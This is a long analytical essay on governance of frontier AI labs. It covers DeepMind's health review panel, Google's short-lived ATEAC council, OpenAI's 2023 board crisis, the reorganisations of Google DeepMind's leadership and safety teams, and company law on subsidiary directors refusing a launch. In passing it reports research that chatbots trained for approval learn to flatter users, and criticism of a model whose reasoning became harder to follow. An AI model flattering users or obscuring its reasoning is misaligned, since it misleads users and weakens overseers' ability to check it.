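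| Funding | £50,000 a year from DeepMind | None announced | No separate fund known |
| Life | 2016 to 2018 | Nine days | Four days after it used its power |
| Cause of death | Google absorbed the health business | A dispute over members | Staff and Microsoft sided with the chief executive |

### DeepMind's health panel

DeepMind Health's main product was Streams, a phone app that alerted doctors and nurses when blood tests suggested acute kidney injury, which is sudden kidney damage with few early symptoms. Streams displayed the results of a standard National Health Service (NHS) formula and didn't use AI. But it needed a great many patient records, and the company asking for them belonged to the same group as Google.

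Suleyman recruited nine reviewers he had never met. In the first annual report of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017), he wrote that DeepMind needed people who would "yell at us". Julian Huppert, a former member of Parliament, chaired the panel, and the other reviewers included Richard Horton, editor of the medical journal The Lancet.

The reviewers signed no confidentiality agreements and could talk to the press whenever they wished. The panel had its own secretariat, chose its own subjects and could hire any expert it could afford without asking DeepMind. Its only duty was to publish an annual report. Hetan Shah, then head of the Royal Statistical Society, told the Science Media Centre that other companies with sensitive data should do the same. These terms were excellent for investigating, but they gave the panel no way to stop a project or make DeepMind follow a recommendation.

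The first report came out on 5 July 2017, two days after a ruling from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator. According to the ICO's *Royal Free* (2017), the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, had broken the law when it gave DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients to test Streams. The patients had not been properly told. The ICO ruled against the hospital because the hospital legally controlled the data, while DeepMind only processed it on the hospital's behalf. The ICO could impose fines of up to £500,000, but it instead asked the hospital to sign an undertaking to establish a proper legal basis for the project and commission an audit.

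DeepMind's work with the Royal Free began in July 2015, before the panel existed, so the reviewers could hardly have prevented the breach. They had much better access to DeepMind than most regulators get, but unlike the ICO, they could not threaten a penalty.

The panel did get some results. Testers it hired found minor security weaknesses, which DeepMind dealt with. It also asked DeepMind to publish its future contracts with public bodies, and DeepMind put its agreements with two more hospitals online. The reviewers wrote that "as far as we can ascertain" DeepMind Health did not share its data with Google, according to Digital Health News' *DeepMind Health told to change its public perception* (2017). But Quartz wrote that they didn't seem entirely sure how DeepMind used AI on health data, despite their special access. The panel had nine part-time reviewers and £50,000 a year, which limited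 how closely it could check the company's claims.

### A warning five months early

In a June 2018 report that DeepMind paid for, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) warned that Alphabet could override DeepMind Health's commitments. The panel asked how far DeepMind Health could protect itself if Alphabet told it to do something it had promised not to do, and whether a new chief executive could undo commitments that went beyond what the law required. It urged DeepMind Health to entrench its separation from both Alphabet and DeepMind, and to make its public promises hold even if its leaders or owners changed their minds.

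The panel's own position was no more secure. Under terms agreed with DeepMind, the panel's chair and a DeepMind representative would nominate new reviewers, but Suleyman, DeepMind's head of applied AI, would approve or reject them. Reviewers would serve for one year at first, with possible extensions, and receive £6,157 a year. The panel still wrote a critical report, but DeepMind could have filled the panel with friendlier people fairly quickly without closing it.

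DeepMind welcomed the reviewers' criticism, and King (2018) wrote in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018* that their "robust challenges make us better". Five months later, Hassabis, Suleyman and King (2018) announced in *Scaling Streams with Google* that the Streams team would join Google. The review panel would close. A statement quoted in BIIA's *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data* explained that the panel had been a governance structure for a UK entity and that the business was about to become part of something global.

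DOTmed attributes the decision to close the panel to DeepMind, and Medical Device Network attributes it to Google. If Google decided, this was an override, because the owner removed a panel that had just asked for protection from the owner. If DeepMind's leaders decided, they closed their own review panel, perhaps willingly, since they called the move to Google a major milestone. Either way, the panel depended on a company structure that Alphabet could change without a vote from the reviewers.

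### Was it right to close the panel?

DeepMind's explanation is reasonable up to a point, since people chosen largely for their knowledge of British health care were not the obvious overseers of a business that Google wanted to take worldwide. But the reviewers had already started preparing for expansion in their 2018 report, which set out twelve principles for judging DeepMind Health and said they should apply across the world. Google could also have added reviewers from other countries. Medical Device Network reported that Google instead announced no plan to create a similar panel or to publish its NHS contracts as DeepMind had done.

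Mallaby's biography offers a different defence, Brin's complaint that outside reviewers had distorted incentives. The panel's members were unpaid at first, so a reputation for toughness was one of the few things they could gain from the job. Yet their reports don't read as if they were trying to look tough. The panel praised DeepMind's openness, said it did not believe the company had a hidden profit motive, and defended Google's cloud servers as highly secure. If anything distorted the members' judgment, it may have been that DeepMind had chosen them.

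Critics of the transfer worried more about patient data than about the panel. Julia Powles, a researcher at New York University, called the transfer an "atrocious breach of trust", DOTmed reported. Phil Booth of the privacy group medConfidential said that DeepMind Health's staff had promised not to give data to Google, so DeepMind's owners handed over the whole team, "data included" (IT Pro's *Google swallows DeepMind's health division*).

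Whether anyone broke a promise depends partly on which promise is meant. Suleyman made his in 2016, and by 2018 DeepMind Health's website said that data would "never be connected to Google accounts or services". In June the panel noticed a problem with this wording, because a breast cancer project was going to use Google's cloud, and asked DeepMind to explain in simple language what "connected" meant. In November Hassabis and colleagues promised only that the data would stay under the hospitals' strict control.

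Google maintained that it could process the records without associating them with its accounts, products or services. Powles called this "sleight of hand", according to Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App*. She was largely right, because although the hospitals' contracts still limited what Google could do with the data, a patient who heard Suleyman's promise in 2016 would not have expected Google to be running the app three years later.

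The hospitals, unlike the reviewers, could refuse to take part in the handover to Google. When it finally happened in September 2019, three hospital trusts moved their work to Google: the Royal Free, Imperial College, and Taunton and Somerset (Fierce Biotech's *DeepMind's health team makes the jump to Google*). Yeovil's hospital had also signed a contract with DeepMind but wasn't on the list.

### Nine days of ATEAC

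Google announced its own council on 26 March 2019, four months after the news that DeepMind's panel would close. Walker (2019) wrote in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* that the council would consider hard cases under Google's AI Principles, such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. It would meet four times that year, starting in April, and Google planned to publish a summary of its discussions.

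Six of the eight members drew relatively little protest: the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the privacy economist Alessandro Acquisti, the mathematician Bubacarr Bah, the former diplomat William Burns, and the AI researchers Joanna Bryson and De Kai. The other two were Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and Dyan Gibbens, who ran a company that made autonomous systems for the defence industry.

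The council could only give advice, and Walker mentioned no budget, staff or right to see documents. It would have been of little use in the test case, because Google could launch the model before the council next met. With meetings every three months, the average wait for the next meeting would be about six weeks if a dangerous test result turned up at a random time.

The council never met. The choice of Gibbens revived a dispute from the year before, when Google's staff had protested against Project Maven. James caused more anger because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Acquisti withdrew on 30 March, saying that this wasn't the right forum for him. Two days later, 855 Google employees had signed a letter against James's appointment, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google’s AI ethics council* (2019). O'Brien and Lerman reported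 in *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny* that the total eventually passed 2,400. Google ended the council on 4 April.

The petition had asked Google to remove James, not to close the council, though its organisers celebrated the closure as a victory (Common Dreams). Google could have removed her and kept the other members. But Pichai had met President Trump at about the time of the announcement, and MIT Technology Review suggested that Google might have chosen James and Gibbens to appease critics on the right. Removing James would have angered those critics, while keeping her would have prolonged the fight with staff. Closing the council was probably the easiest option, because no one outside Google had the right to keep it open.

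ATEAC's end shows that Google's managers could create and abolish an outside panel in nine days without anyone else's consent. It is not proof that Google punishes outside critics, because the council never reviewed anything. The council also had no particular role in DeepMind's work. Opposition from Google's own staff brought it down, which is a problem for people who hope that staff and outside experts will restrain a company together.

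ATEAC's members had no way to hold Google to their advice, and people who disagreed about Google's motives broadly agreed that the council was weak. Bryson, who had planned to stay, told O'Brien and Lerman that she didn't think Google wanted the members just as "a poster on a wall". Ben Wagner, an AI researcher, described such councils as "ethics-washing", a show of ethics meant to ward off regulation. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, thought they were a positive step but said that the chief executive ultimately decided which suggestions to adopt.

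When Google closed ATEAC, it promised to find "different ways of getting outside opinions" but didn't name any (Bergen, 2019, *Google Scraps New AI Ethics Council After Outcry*). Walker had described the council as a complement to Google's internal reviews, which continued after it closed. By 2021 the highest of these was the Advanced Technology Review Council. Google may have consulted outsiders in other ways, but its own executives had the formal job of reviewing its hardest cases.

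### OpenAI's board uses its power

OpenAI's directors had the authority that both panels lacked. OpenAI was a nonprofit that controlled a commercial company, so no shareholder could vote the directors out. On 17 November 2023 they dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed Greg Brockman, another co-founder, from the board. They said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them.

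The directors appointed Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive, then replaced her with Emmett Shear when she tried to bring Altman back. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department (Good Morning America). More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report based on Bloomberg's coverage. The board agreed on 21 November to take Altman back. Three directors, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever, lost their seats (Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*).

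According to OpenAI's summary, WilmerHale, a law firm hired to review the board's removal of Altman, found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion. It also found that they had acted in a hurry, without warning key stakeholders or giving Altman a chance to respond, and had not expected to destabilise the company. Murati said in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if Altman had not returned.

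Microsoft was not OpenAI's parent and had no seat on its board, so it couldn't overrule the directors. Offering jobs to OpenAI's employees was still enough for it to prevail. Google would have an even easier time in a dispute with DeepMind's leaders, because companies in its group already employ DeepMind's staff and own the computers they use.

WilmerHale found that Altman's dismissal arose from a loss of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development, though many people remember the episode as a fight over AI safety. The new board, which published the summary of WilmerHale's findings, had reasons to want the matter settled. Still, Toner's account is also largely about trust. She said that Altman had lied to other directors to get her off the board after she co-wrote a paper that praised Anthropic's approach to safety over OpenAI's (Fortune (2024)). The directors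 were already discussing whether to fire him.

Trust is partly a safety matter, though, for a board that gets most of its facts from the chief executive. Murati said in sworn testimony in 2026 that Altman had incorrectly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the company's internal safety board (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). Toner and McCauley complained of "resistance to thorough oversight" in a joint statement after the review (Techlife News, 2024, *OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman After Investigation*). OpenAI's directors never ordered a halt to a particular model, so nobody overruled such an order. But directors in the test case may not learn that there is anything to halt if they can't rely on what executives tell them.

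### What better design would have changed

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) is a guide to these choices, published seven months before the crisis at OpenAI. It covers a board's responsibilities, legal structure, members, voting rules and resources. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier don't think one design suits every company, and they see an ethics board as an extra layer of defence, which mostly supports or duplicates other safeguards.

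Schuett and colleagues' most useful distinction here is between internal and external boards. An internal board is part of the company, so it can get information more easily. They note that one, DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee, played a key role in the release of AlphaFold. But management can disband an internal board at will. An external board is a separate legal entity with a contract that can bind the company. DeepMind's health reviewers were outsiders, but they had signed only a simple pledge, so their panel was about as easy to close as an internal committee.

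Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on what users may post on Facebook and Instagram, has much better protection. Meta pays into a trust several years in advance, and the trust funds a separate company that contracts with the board's members. When Schuett and colleagues wrote, the board had 22 members and a budget of $20 million a year, and they knew of no other AI company's ethics board that could make binding decisions. But Meta loses very little from a ruling on a post compared with what Google would lose by holding back a flagship model. Schuett and colleagues expect many companies to resist giving a board this much power.

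Advance funding and a proper contract would have helped DeepMind's health panel most. If its budget had stayed at £50,000, the panel would have cost a little over £105,000 a year including fees for nine reviewers, or roughly £320,000 over three years, a trivial sum for DeepMind. The panel would also have needed to be a separate legal entity, with a contract that passed to Google along with Streams. The reviewers could then have kept examining the app after the move, though they couldn't have stopped the move.

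ATEAC needed a better process for choosing its first members. Schuett and colleagues stress the importance of this choice and often favour leaving it to a special committee with enough time and expertise. Such a committee might have asked Google's staff for their views before the announcement. They also recommend that a board should need a special majority and a special reason to remove a member. This rule would have been less helpful, because it would probably have kept James on the council and left the petitioners angry. Even if ATEAC had been popular, it would have met only four times a year and had no authority.

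An advisory board can at least resign in public. In 2022, nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at Axon, the maker of Taser stun guns, resigned after the company announced plans for Taser-armed drones in schools without consulting them. A mass resignation attracts attention, but it removes the people most willing to object next time.

OpenAI's board is the hardest to strengthen through formal rules, because it already had binding power and no owner above it. Better information might have helped. Schuett and colleagues warn that a company can withhold facts from a board or bury them in long documents, so they suggest that members get to know a few trusted employees and check what management says. OpenAI later added an anonymous whistleblower hotline.

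The directors might also have done better with a smaller demand. A board that can dismiss a chief executive can presumably order him to delay a launch. Employees who would resign over the loss of a popular leader may well tolerate a two-month delay, particularly if the board can show them a worrying test result. OpenAI's directors instead asked everyone to accept a sudden dismissal justified by a vague sentence about candour.

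A panel that could stop Gemini in the test case would need direct access to test results, the right to call a meeting within days, and a contract binding both Google and DeepMind not to launch until the panel had voted. The proposed 3-3-3 board would have had enough votes to stop the launch, but much would still have depended on how quickly it learned of the danger. Schuett and colleagues think the worst legal consequence of ignoring even an external board would be liability for breach of contract, so the agreed penalty would have to exceed the profit from the launch.

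## Does influence inside the company last?

Hassabis came to prefer a seat among Google's decision-makers to a board with protected votes. Google has spent much of the time since 2023 chasing a rival, first OpenAI's ChatGPT and later the coding models of Anthropic and OpenAI. This has been a fairly hard test of whether he would keep his influence and use it for safety.

### A bigger laboratory, closer to the products

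After years of trying to keep its distance from Google, DeepMind merged with Google Brain in April 2023. In their message to staff, *Google DeepMind*, Pichai and Hassabis said the new unit's research would "help power the next generation of our products and services". In return, Hassabis got Brain's researchers, Google's computers and the job of leading work on the company's most capable general AI systems.

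Hassabis shared control with Dean, who had co-founded Brain. Dean became Google's chief scientist, reporting to Pichai, who put him in charge of the most important technical projects, beginning with the series of models that became Gemini. So from the start, one of the people leading Gemini could go to Pichai without going through Hassabis.

In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis wrote that the work needed "greater speed, stronger collaboration and execution" and simpler decision-making. He also announced a scientific board, led by Kavukcuoglu, to oversee the direction of the unit's research. Five insiders would choose its members: Hassabis, Legg, Dean, Kavukcuoglu and Zoubin Ghahramani, who came from Brain. Six years earlier, the founders had wanted outsiders with the power to stop a system.

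The merger also changed what Google needed from the laboratory. 虎嗅网's *DeepMind伦理学家Iason Gabriel：AI发展需哲学视角与伦理框架* (2026), a Chinese profile of a political philosopher who joined DeepMind in 2017, says that the room for pure research shrank sharply and that Google's future came to depend on DeepMind's technical success. Hassabis compared the situation to a war in which OpenAI and Microsoft had driven their tanks onto the lawn. Google's dependence on DeepMind made him more valuable to the company, which should have helped him get his way on most things. It also made a refusal to launch far more harmful to Google than when DeepMind was mainly playing Go.

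Gabriel's own work is modest evidence that people inside the company can influence it. He argued that a chatbot trained to win users' approval will learn to flatter them, because flattery is the easiest way to get it, and according to the profile this research affected how Google trains Gemini. A board with a veto probably wouldn't have achieved this, because flattery wouldn't be grounds for halting a model. But Google could follow his advice without giving up a launch.

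Hassabis's position probably peaked in the spring of 2024. Early that year, Gemini embarrassed Google by generating historically inaccurate pictures of people. Constantin (2026), in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, writes that Hassabis demanded more control after the failure and won it. In April, Google moved the remaining model-building teams in Google Research into his unit, Google DeepMind, and product groups would now have to go there for models. This was his best chance to slow something down, because he had both the title and the people.

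Other staff had less freedom to raise objections. In the same April memo, Google told employees that the company was not a place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics".

### The reporting lines move

When Kavukcuoglu, Hassabis's deputy, was promoted in June 2025, he also began reporting to Pichai, and Reuters reported that he would move from London to California. According to Semafor's *Google names new chief AI architect to advance developments*, Google had by then taken the lead on some important AI benchmarks after trailing its competitors, and was under pressure to make more use of its models' capabilities. Pichai could now discuss Gemini with the person running it without Hassabis present. If Hassabis and Pichai had disagreed about a launch, Kavukcuoglu would have had to choose between them, and Pichai was also Hassabis's boss.

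Kavukcuoglu gradually became responsible for overseeing Gemini, according to *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times. At an event in June 2026, someone asked Brin, who had come out of retirement to work on AI, how he divided responsibilities with the two men. He said he poked and prodded the team, but that Kavukcuoglu "actually organizes the groups and has them deliver stuff".

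Hassabis formally stopped being DeepMind's CEO on 5 August 2026. According to memos quoted in 9to5Google's *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role*, Kavukcuoglu would run Gemini's development, frontier research, and the Gemini app and developer teams. Hassabis would work with Pichai on "strategic and global AGI matters" and advise Kavukcuoglu and the unit's other leaders. An Alphabet spokesperson said Hassabis would have few direct reports, according to *Google shakes up AI leadership as DeepMind chief shifts role*.

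Hassabis's new title of chair gives him less power than it suggests. The chair of an ordinary company leads a board that can dismiss the chief executive. But Google DeepMind is a unit of Google, and Kavukcuoglu answers to Pichai, so Hassabis can't remove Kavukcuoglu or order him to stop. Hassabis is also chief scientist of Alphabet, which puts him closer to the top of the group, but the memos describe both jobs as advice and strategy.

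Nobody replaced Hassabis as chief executive, and Kavukcuoglu runs the unit as a senior vice president. Some employees saw this as a further loss of influence for DeepMind, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle*. Three engineers complained of much the same thing to Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, and one of them called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". A chief executive is expected to speak for an organisation, while a senior vice president is one of several people who run parts of Google for Pichai, though it's easy to read too much into a title.

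Dean left the same day to start Discovery Loop with Oriol Vinyals, who had co-led Gemini, and the engineers Sanjay Ghemawat and Quoc Le. A Google spokesperson told Axios that Dean's departure and Hassabis's move were unconnected. The Information reported talk inside Google that Dean had become less central to Gemini, so losing him may have hurt the model less than the headlines suggested.

Dean's departure affected staff with safety concerns differently. Turner had built his campaign against the Pentagon deal around Dean and wanted him to lead a new review body. If Google had agreed in the spring, the body would have lost its leader by August. As when Page stepped down, influence that depended on one person ended when he left.

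### Was Hassabis pushed?

The case that he was pushed starts with the delays to Gemini 3.5 Pro. Google announced the model in May 2026 and promised it for June, then missed that date and another in mid-July. By August it had missed three, according to Nolan. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that Google's strongest released model ranked behind those of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese laboratories. Noam Shazeer, another of Gemini's leaders, had left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis, had left for Anthropic. One engineer said Google usually responds to underperformance with "a huge reorg".

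Cai adds that senior leaders at Google Cloud, which sells Gemini to businesses, cheered the change. People who had worked with Hassabis said he often put science ahead of making money and had worked against projects that might have brought Alphabet new revenue or a better place in the AI race. His allies inside Google rejected that description.

If the complaint is true, it's also some of the best evidence that Hassabis had influence, because he apparently got Google to give up money. But Cai's sources say he did it for science, with a Nobel Prize as one of DeepMind's business objectives, and they don't mention a launch that he delayed because it was dangerous. By their account, such refusals also made him unpopular with managers who wanted more products. Those managers were still there when his position weakened, and they were pleased to see someone else take over.

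The model's delay also doesn't show that caution prevailed. Three engineers blamed the delays on Google's failure to give coding enough priority. Google said in August that the model was in testing, but a company would say that whether the delay came from caution or from giving coding too little priority.

*Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (Albergotti, 2026) gives a kinder account. Two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking said nobody had forced him out and that he got little satisfaction from being a technology executive. He cared more about using AI to cure diseases and making sure it doesn't accidentally cause a catastrophe. Pichai also wrote that he and Hassabis had long been discussing a role that would let Hassabis concentrate on the future of AGI.

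People close to Hassabis have an obvious reason to prefer this version, but the dates partly support it. Kavukcuoglu got his direct line to Pichai in June 2025. That was five months before Gemini 3 came out and closed much of the gap with Google's rivals, and about a year before Gemini 3.5 Pro ran late. The missed deadlines can't have started the shift, although they may well have determined when Google announced it.

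The Information took a third view, that the news didn't mean much because Kavukcuoglu had already been running DeepMind day to day. The change may not affect safety either. Kavukcuoglu has spent 13 years at the laboratory, and Hassabis told staff that Kavukcuoglu had championed its mission from the start. He may be just as careful as his former boss. But he has kept a low profile, so outsiders have little idea how he would respond to an alarming test result. Google's plan to spend as much as $205 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026 also puts him under pressure to deliver quickly.

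The third view is also less comforting than it sounds. If little changed in August, it is because Hassabis had given up control of Gemini about a year earlier, while he was still chief executive. During that year, his title overstated his influence.

Google disputes most of the more pessimistic interpretations. A spokesperson told Nolan that power was not shifting to California, that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London, and that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and "research autonomy" under Kavukcuoglu. Even if sincere, these assurances concern only operational autonomy, which Google can withdraw. The person now in charge of Gemini works at Google's headquarters in Mountain View, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that power is not shifting to California.

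Most likely Hassabis wanted to leave the daily work and Google wanted someone else to do it. For the test case, his reasons matter less than what he can still do. As chief executive, he could have refused to hand over a model that his testers thought dangerous. Pichai could have overruled him, but only knowingly and at the risk of a very public resignation. Now Kavukcuoglu can approve a launch without Hassabis's agreement. To stop a launch, Hassabis would first have to hear about the danger and then persuade either Kavukcuoglu or Pichai, who both want the model released.

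He does have one new advantage. He no longer has to ship models to keep his job, so he can risk being unpopular with Google Cloud. He could also still resign. That threat has some force because Alphabet's shares fell 4% on the day of the announcement, although investors were also reacting to Dean's departure. Whether his new freedom makes up for his lost authority depends almost entirely on how much Pichai listens to him.

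### Where the safety staff went

While Hassabis's job was changing, Google moved its safety staff three times. In January 2024 it broke up the Responsible Innovation team, which had checked internal projects against the AI Principles. Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* reports that the team's founder and leader, Jen Gennai, left suddenly. It also reports that 90% of the team moved to trust and safety, part of the global affairs division, while the rest stayed where they were. BTW Media's *Google splits up a key AI ethics watchdog* reports that a second influential member, Sara Tangdall, left that month, and that the changes came shortly after Pichai had put responsible AI at the top of Google's priorities for 2024.

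The second move, that April, went in the opposite direction and brought Responsible AI researchers from Google Research into DeepMind. Together, the two moves can be read as a sensible plan. People who study how models go wrong worked next to the people building them, and people who check finished products joined the larger team that polices products, where Google said it was investing more in testing. The Responsible Innovation staff may have had more effect there than as a small separate group.

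The third move doesn't fit that plan. In September 2026, Google moved the 90-person AI responsibility team from DeepMind to global affairs. The team tests models for risks such as biological weapons and studies how chatbots affect users psychologically. Its members are the people most likely to find the danger in the test case, and the move took them away from the developers Google had wanted them close to in 2024.

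According to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which relies on the Wall Street Journal's report, the staff feared they would lose access to what Gemini's developers were doing and so be unable to ask the right research questions. Some asked to transfer to research teams that would remain in DeepMind, but Google refused.

Google answered that many of its teams work on safety, and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together was "strengthening their ability to inform safety for our models and products". This argument has some merit. Auditors usually work outside the department they audit because it's awkward to fail a colleague's work, and a tester might be under more pressure if their manager has to ship Gemini. A larger group can also share methods and cover for people who leave.

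But global affairs was a strange place to put the testers if the aim was independence. The division manages Google's relations with governments and the public, and its president had defended the Pentagon deal to staff in April. A finding that Gemini could help someone make a biological weapon would hurt Google in Washington and Brussels. The division's managers might press for a delay to avoid a scandal, or they might worry first about how to word the finding.

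Extra layers of management could weaken warnings even if everyone means well. If, for illustration, each manager passes on a warning at full strength 80% of the time, it arrives intact 64% of the time after two managers and 41% after four. Testers who can speak to the developers directly avoid most of this problem, so the effect of the move depends on whether Google preserved that access. The refused transfers are a poor sign, though any manager has to refuse some requests to keep a team.

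The move also casts some doubt on the idea that Hassabis now has influence over AGI at a higher level. His new job includes the effects of AGI on society, but within weeks of his taking it, Google was moving a team that studied such effects to a different division. It isn't publicly known whether he approved, thought the change didn't matter, or objected and was overruled. It's also unclear who now signs off on the safety of a new Gemini model. After the reorganisations, the developers report to Pichai through Kavukcuoglu, the testers belong to another division, and Hassabis advises from outside both. If they disagree, Pichai, who runs the company that wants the launch, is the obvious person to settle it.

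### Signs of influence since September

Hassabis is still active in the public debate about AGI. On 16 September, Google DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute, which he leads with Legg and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president. It will study what happens when AGI arrives, from safety to ways of giving everyone a stake in the growth it brings (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). When the institute launched, Legg warned that AI's abilities must not run ahead of safety, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report. He called Amodei's proposal to slow the release of frontier models worth considering.

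One of the institute's first three essays, by the DeepMind researchers Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, criticised OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra because its reasoning had become harder for people to follow. They argued that competition gives companies less reason to keep reasoning readable, and that regulation could help. Publishing the essay did Google little harm, because the model belonged to a competitor. But the kind of regulation they suggested would also apply to Google, and a company that cared only about its own freedom might have asked them to leave out that suggestion.

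*被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026), which covers Hassabis's interview with the Wall Street Journal, reports that by October he expected AGI within two to three years. He also said it was wrong to regulate something people don't yet understand, because bad rules do more harm than having none. This is in tension with the watchdog he proposed in July but doesn't flatly contradict it, since the watchdog's tests would be voluntary at first. But if regulation waits, more would depend on what people inside the companies do in the meantime, which is short by his own forecast.

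An institute and a newspaper interview show that Hassabis has a public audience. The clearest evidence that Google listens to him too would be a Gemini release that it postponed or restricted on his advice. Google gave up a chance of business when it withdrew from the drone-swarm contest in February 2026, but it isn't known whether Hassabis had any part in that decision, and he was still chief executive then.

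Smaller signs would also count. The institute could publish an essay as critical of Gemini as the first one was of Astra. Google could let the 90 testers take their findings straight to Hassabis, or add a release rule requiring the chair to see the results before a launch. A written rule would be a step towards the formal rights he stopped asking for. Google could still repeal it, but staff would know if a launch went ahead before he had seen the results.

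## What company law lets a subsidiary refuse

Google can repeal any release rule that it writes for itself. A rule in the laboratory's own rulebook might be safer, because DeepMind Technologies Limited is still a separate English company with its own directors, named in its 2024 accounts as Kenneth Yi and Valentine Bohan. If they decided that a model was too dangerous to hand over, English law would let them refuse, even if their only shareholder wanted it. But the law would do very little to stop the shareholder from removing them afterwards.

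### The directors' duty and the owner's votes

Directors of an English company owe their duties to the company, not directly to its owners. Section 172 of the Companies Act 2006 requires them to do what they believe in good faith will make the company succeed for the benefit of its members, meaning its shareholders. In doing so, they must consider the long-term consequences, the community, the environment and the company's reputation. Section 173 requires them to use independent judgment. A director who honestly believed that a launch would end in mass deaths and ruin the company could therefore vote against it, even if Google had ordered it.

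But DeepMind Technologies has only one member, a company that Alphabet owns, so "the benefit of its members" means that company's benefit. The directors are to consider public safety, but it isn't the aim they must serve. If Alphabet has seen the test results and still wants to launch, the directors will struggle to argue that they understand Alphabet's interests better than Alphabet does. Section 172 also allows for companies with wider purposes. A laboratory could make public safety a purpose in its articles of association, the rules that govern how an English company runs itself. Its directors would then have to pursue it, though the owner could still change the articles.

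The owner can also replace the directors. Section 168 of the *Companies Act 2006* lets shareholders remove a director by a simple majority, whatever the company has promised that director. They must do this at a meeting, normally with 28 days' notice. According to the Act's official notes, requiring a meeting protects the director's right to be heard.

Google probably wouldn't have to wait that long. A sole shareholder can usually appoint three new directors by signing a document, and they can outvote the two who refused. Under the standard articles in *The Companies (Model Articles) Regulations 2008*, which apply unless a company chooses different ones, shareholders can also order the directors to take a particular step if 75% of the votes support it.

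So a refusal might last only an afternoon, and it wouldn't stop the launch. It would still have some value, because Google would have to overrule the directors knowingly, and the company would have to report any change of directors to the public register. That is more than a worried researcher can usually achieve.

Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, gives subsidiary directors even less reason to resist. In the leading case, Panhandle Eastern decided to spin off Anadarko, its wholly owned oil and gas subsidiary, to Panhandle's shareholders. Before completing the spin-off, Panhandle changed some contracts between the two companies. Once independent, Anadarko sued Panhandle and three of its own former directors for agreeing to the changes, but lost. Justice Walsh wrote in *Anadarko Petroleum Corp. v. Panhandle Eastern Corp.* (1988) that directors of a wholly owned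 subsidiary only have to manage it in the best interests of the parent and the parent's shareholders.

The law professor Gouvin supports the Delaware rule because he thinks a director who owed duties to anyone besides the parent would be in an untenable position. This is a reasonable argument for ordinary subsidiaries, whose directors could hardly do their jobs if every instruction might be a breach of duty. It is less persuasive for a laboratory that might build something catastrophic, where a conflict between the owner's wishes and the directors' duties could be useful. A federal court disagreed with the Delaware rule in *First American Corp. v. Al-Nahyan* (1998), finding that directors of a wholly owned subsidiary owe duties to the subsidiary itself, though this does not mean they owe duties to the public.

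### Where obedience ends

A sole shareholder can forgive most breaches of directors' duties, since a solvent company's money is in effect the shareholder's own, but it can't authorise a crime. If a launch would break an AI safety statute, the directors should refuse, and an order from the parent company wouldn't excuse them if they complied. This rule doesn't help in the hard version of the test case, where the launch is reckless but legal.

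A subsidiary's obedience to its parent also has limits when the subsidiary is running out of money, because its creditors then stand to lose. In *BTI v Sequana* (2022), the UK Supreme Court held that directors must consider creditors' interests once insolvency is close enough. American courts have been less clear. After an insurance group and its subsidiary both went bankrupt, a trust that had taken over the subsidiary's legal claims sued the directors of both companies, and Delaware's Court of Chancery dismissed the case (WilmerHale, *Delaware Court of Chancery Decision Signals Greater Protection for Business Judgment*, 2006). *Duties of Directors of Wholly-Owned, Financially Troubled Subsidiaries* (Pileggi, 2011) reported that Delaware's courts had yet to give clear guidance on the subject.

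Insolvency would be unlikely to help DeepMind's directors resist Google. If Google LLC withdrew its promise of financial support during a dispute, the directors might have to put creditors first, and the obvious way to get creditors paid would be to accept Google's terms.

### A safety veto in the articles

Suppose a laboratory's articles bar the company from releasing a model or handing it to anyone else once its safety committee has voted to halt it. The directors must obey the articles, so they can't lawfully launch the model while that rule remains.

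If Google's side holds every share, it can delete the rule, because section 21 of the Act lets shareholders change the articles with 75% of the votes. It could pass the resolution and order the launch on the same day.

The laboratory might try to entrench the rule, which means making it harder to change than the rest of the articles. Section 22 allows this, and the articles could require the safety committee's consent to delete the rule. But under the same section, entrenchment never prevents a change that all the members have agreed to. If the parent is the only member, it can agree to the change alone, so entrenchment gives the rule almost no protection in a wholly owned subsidiary.

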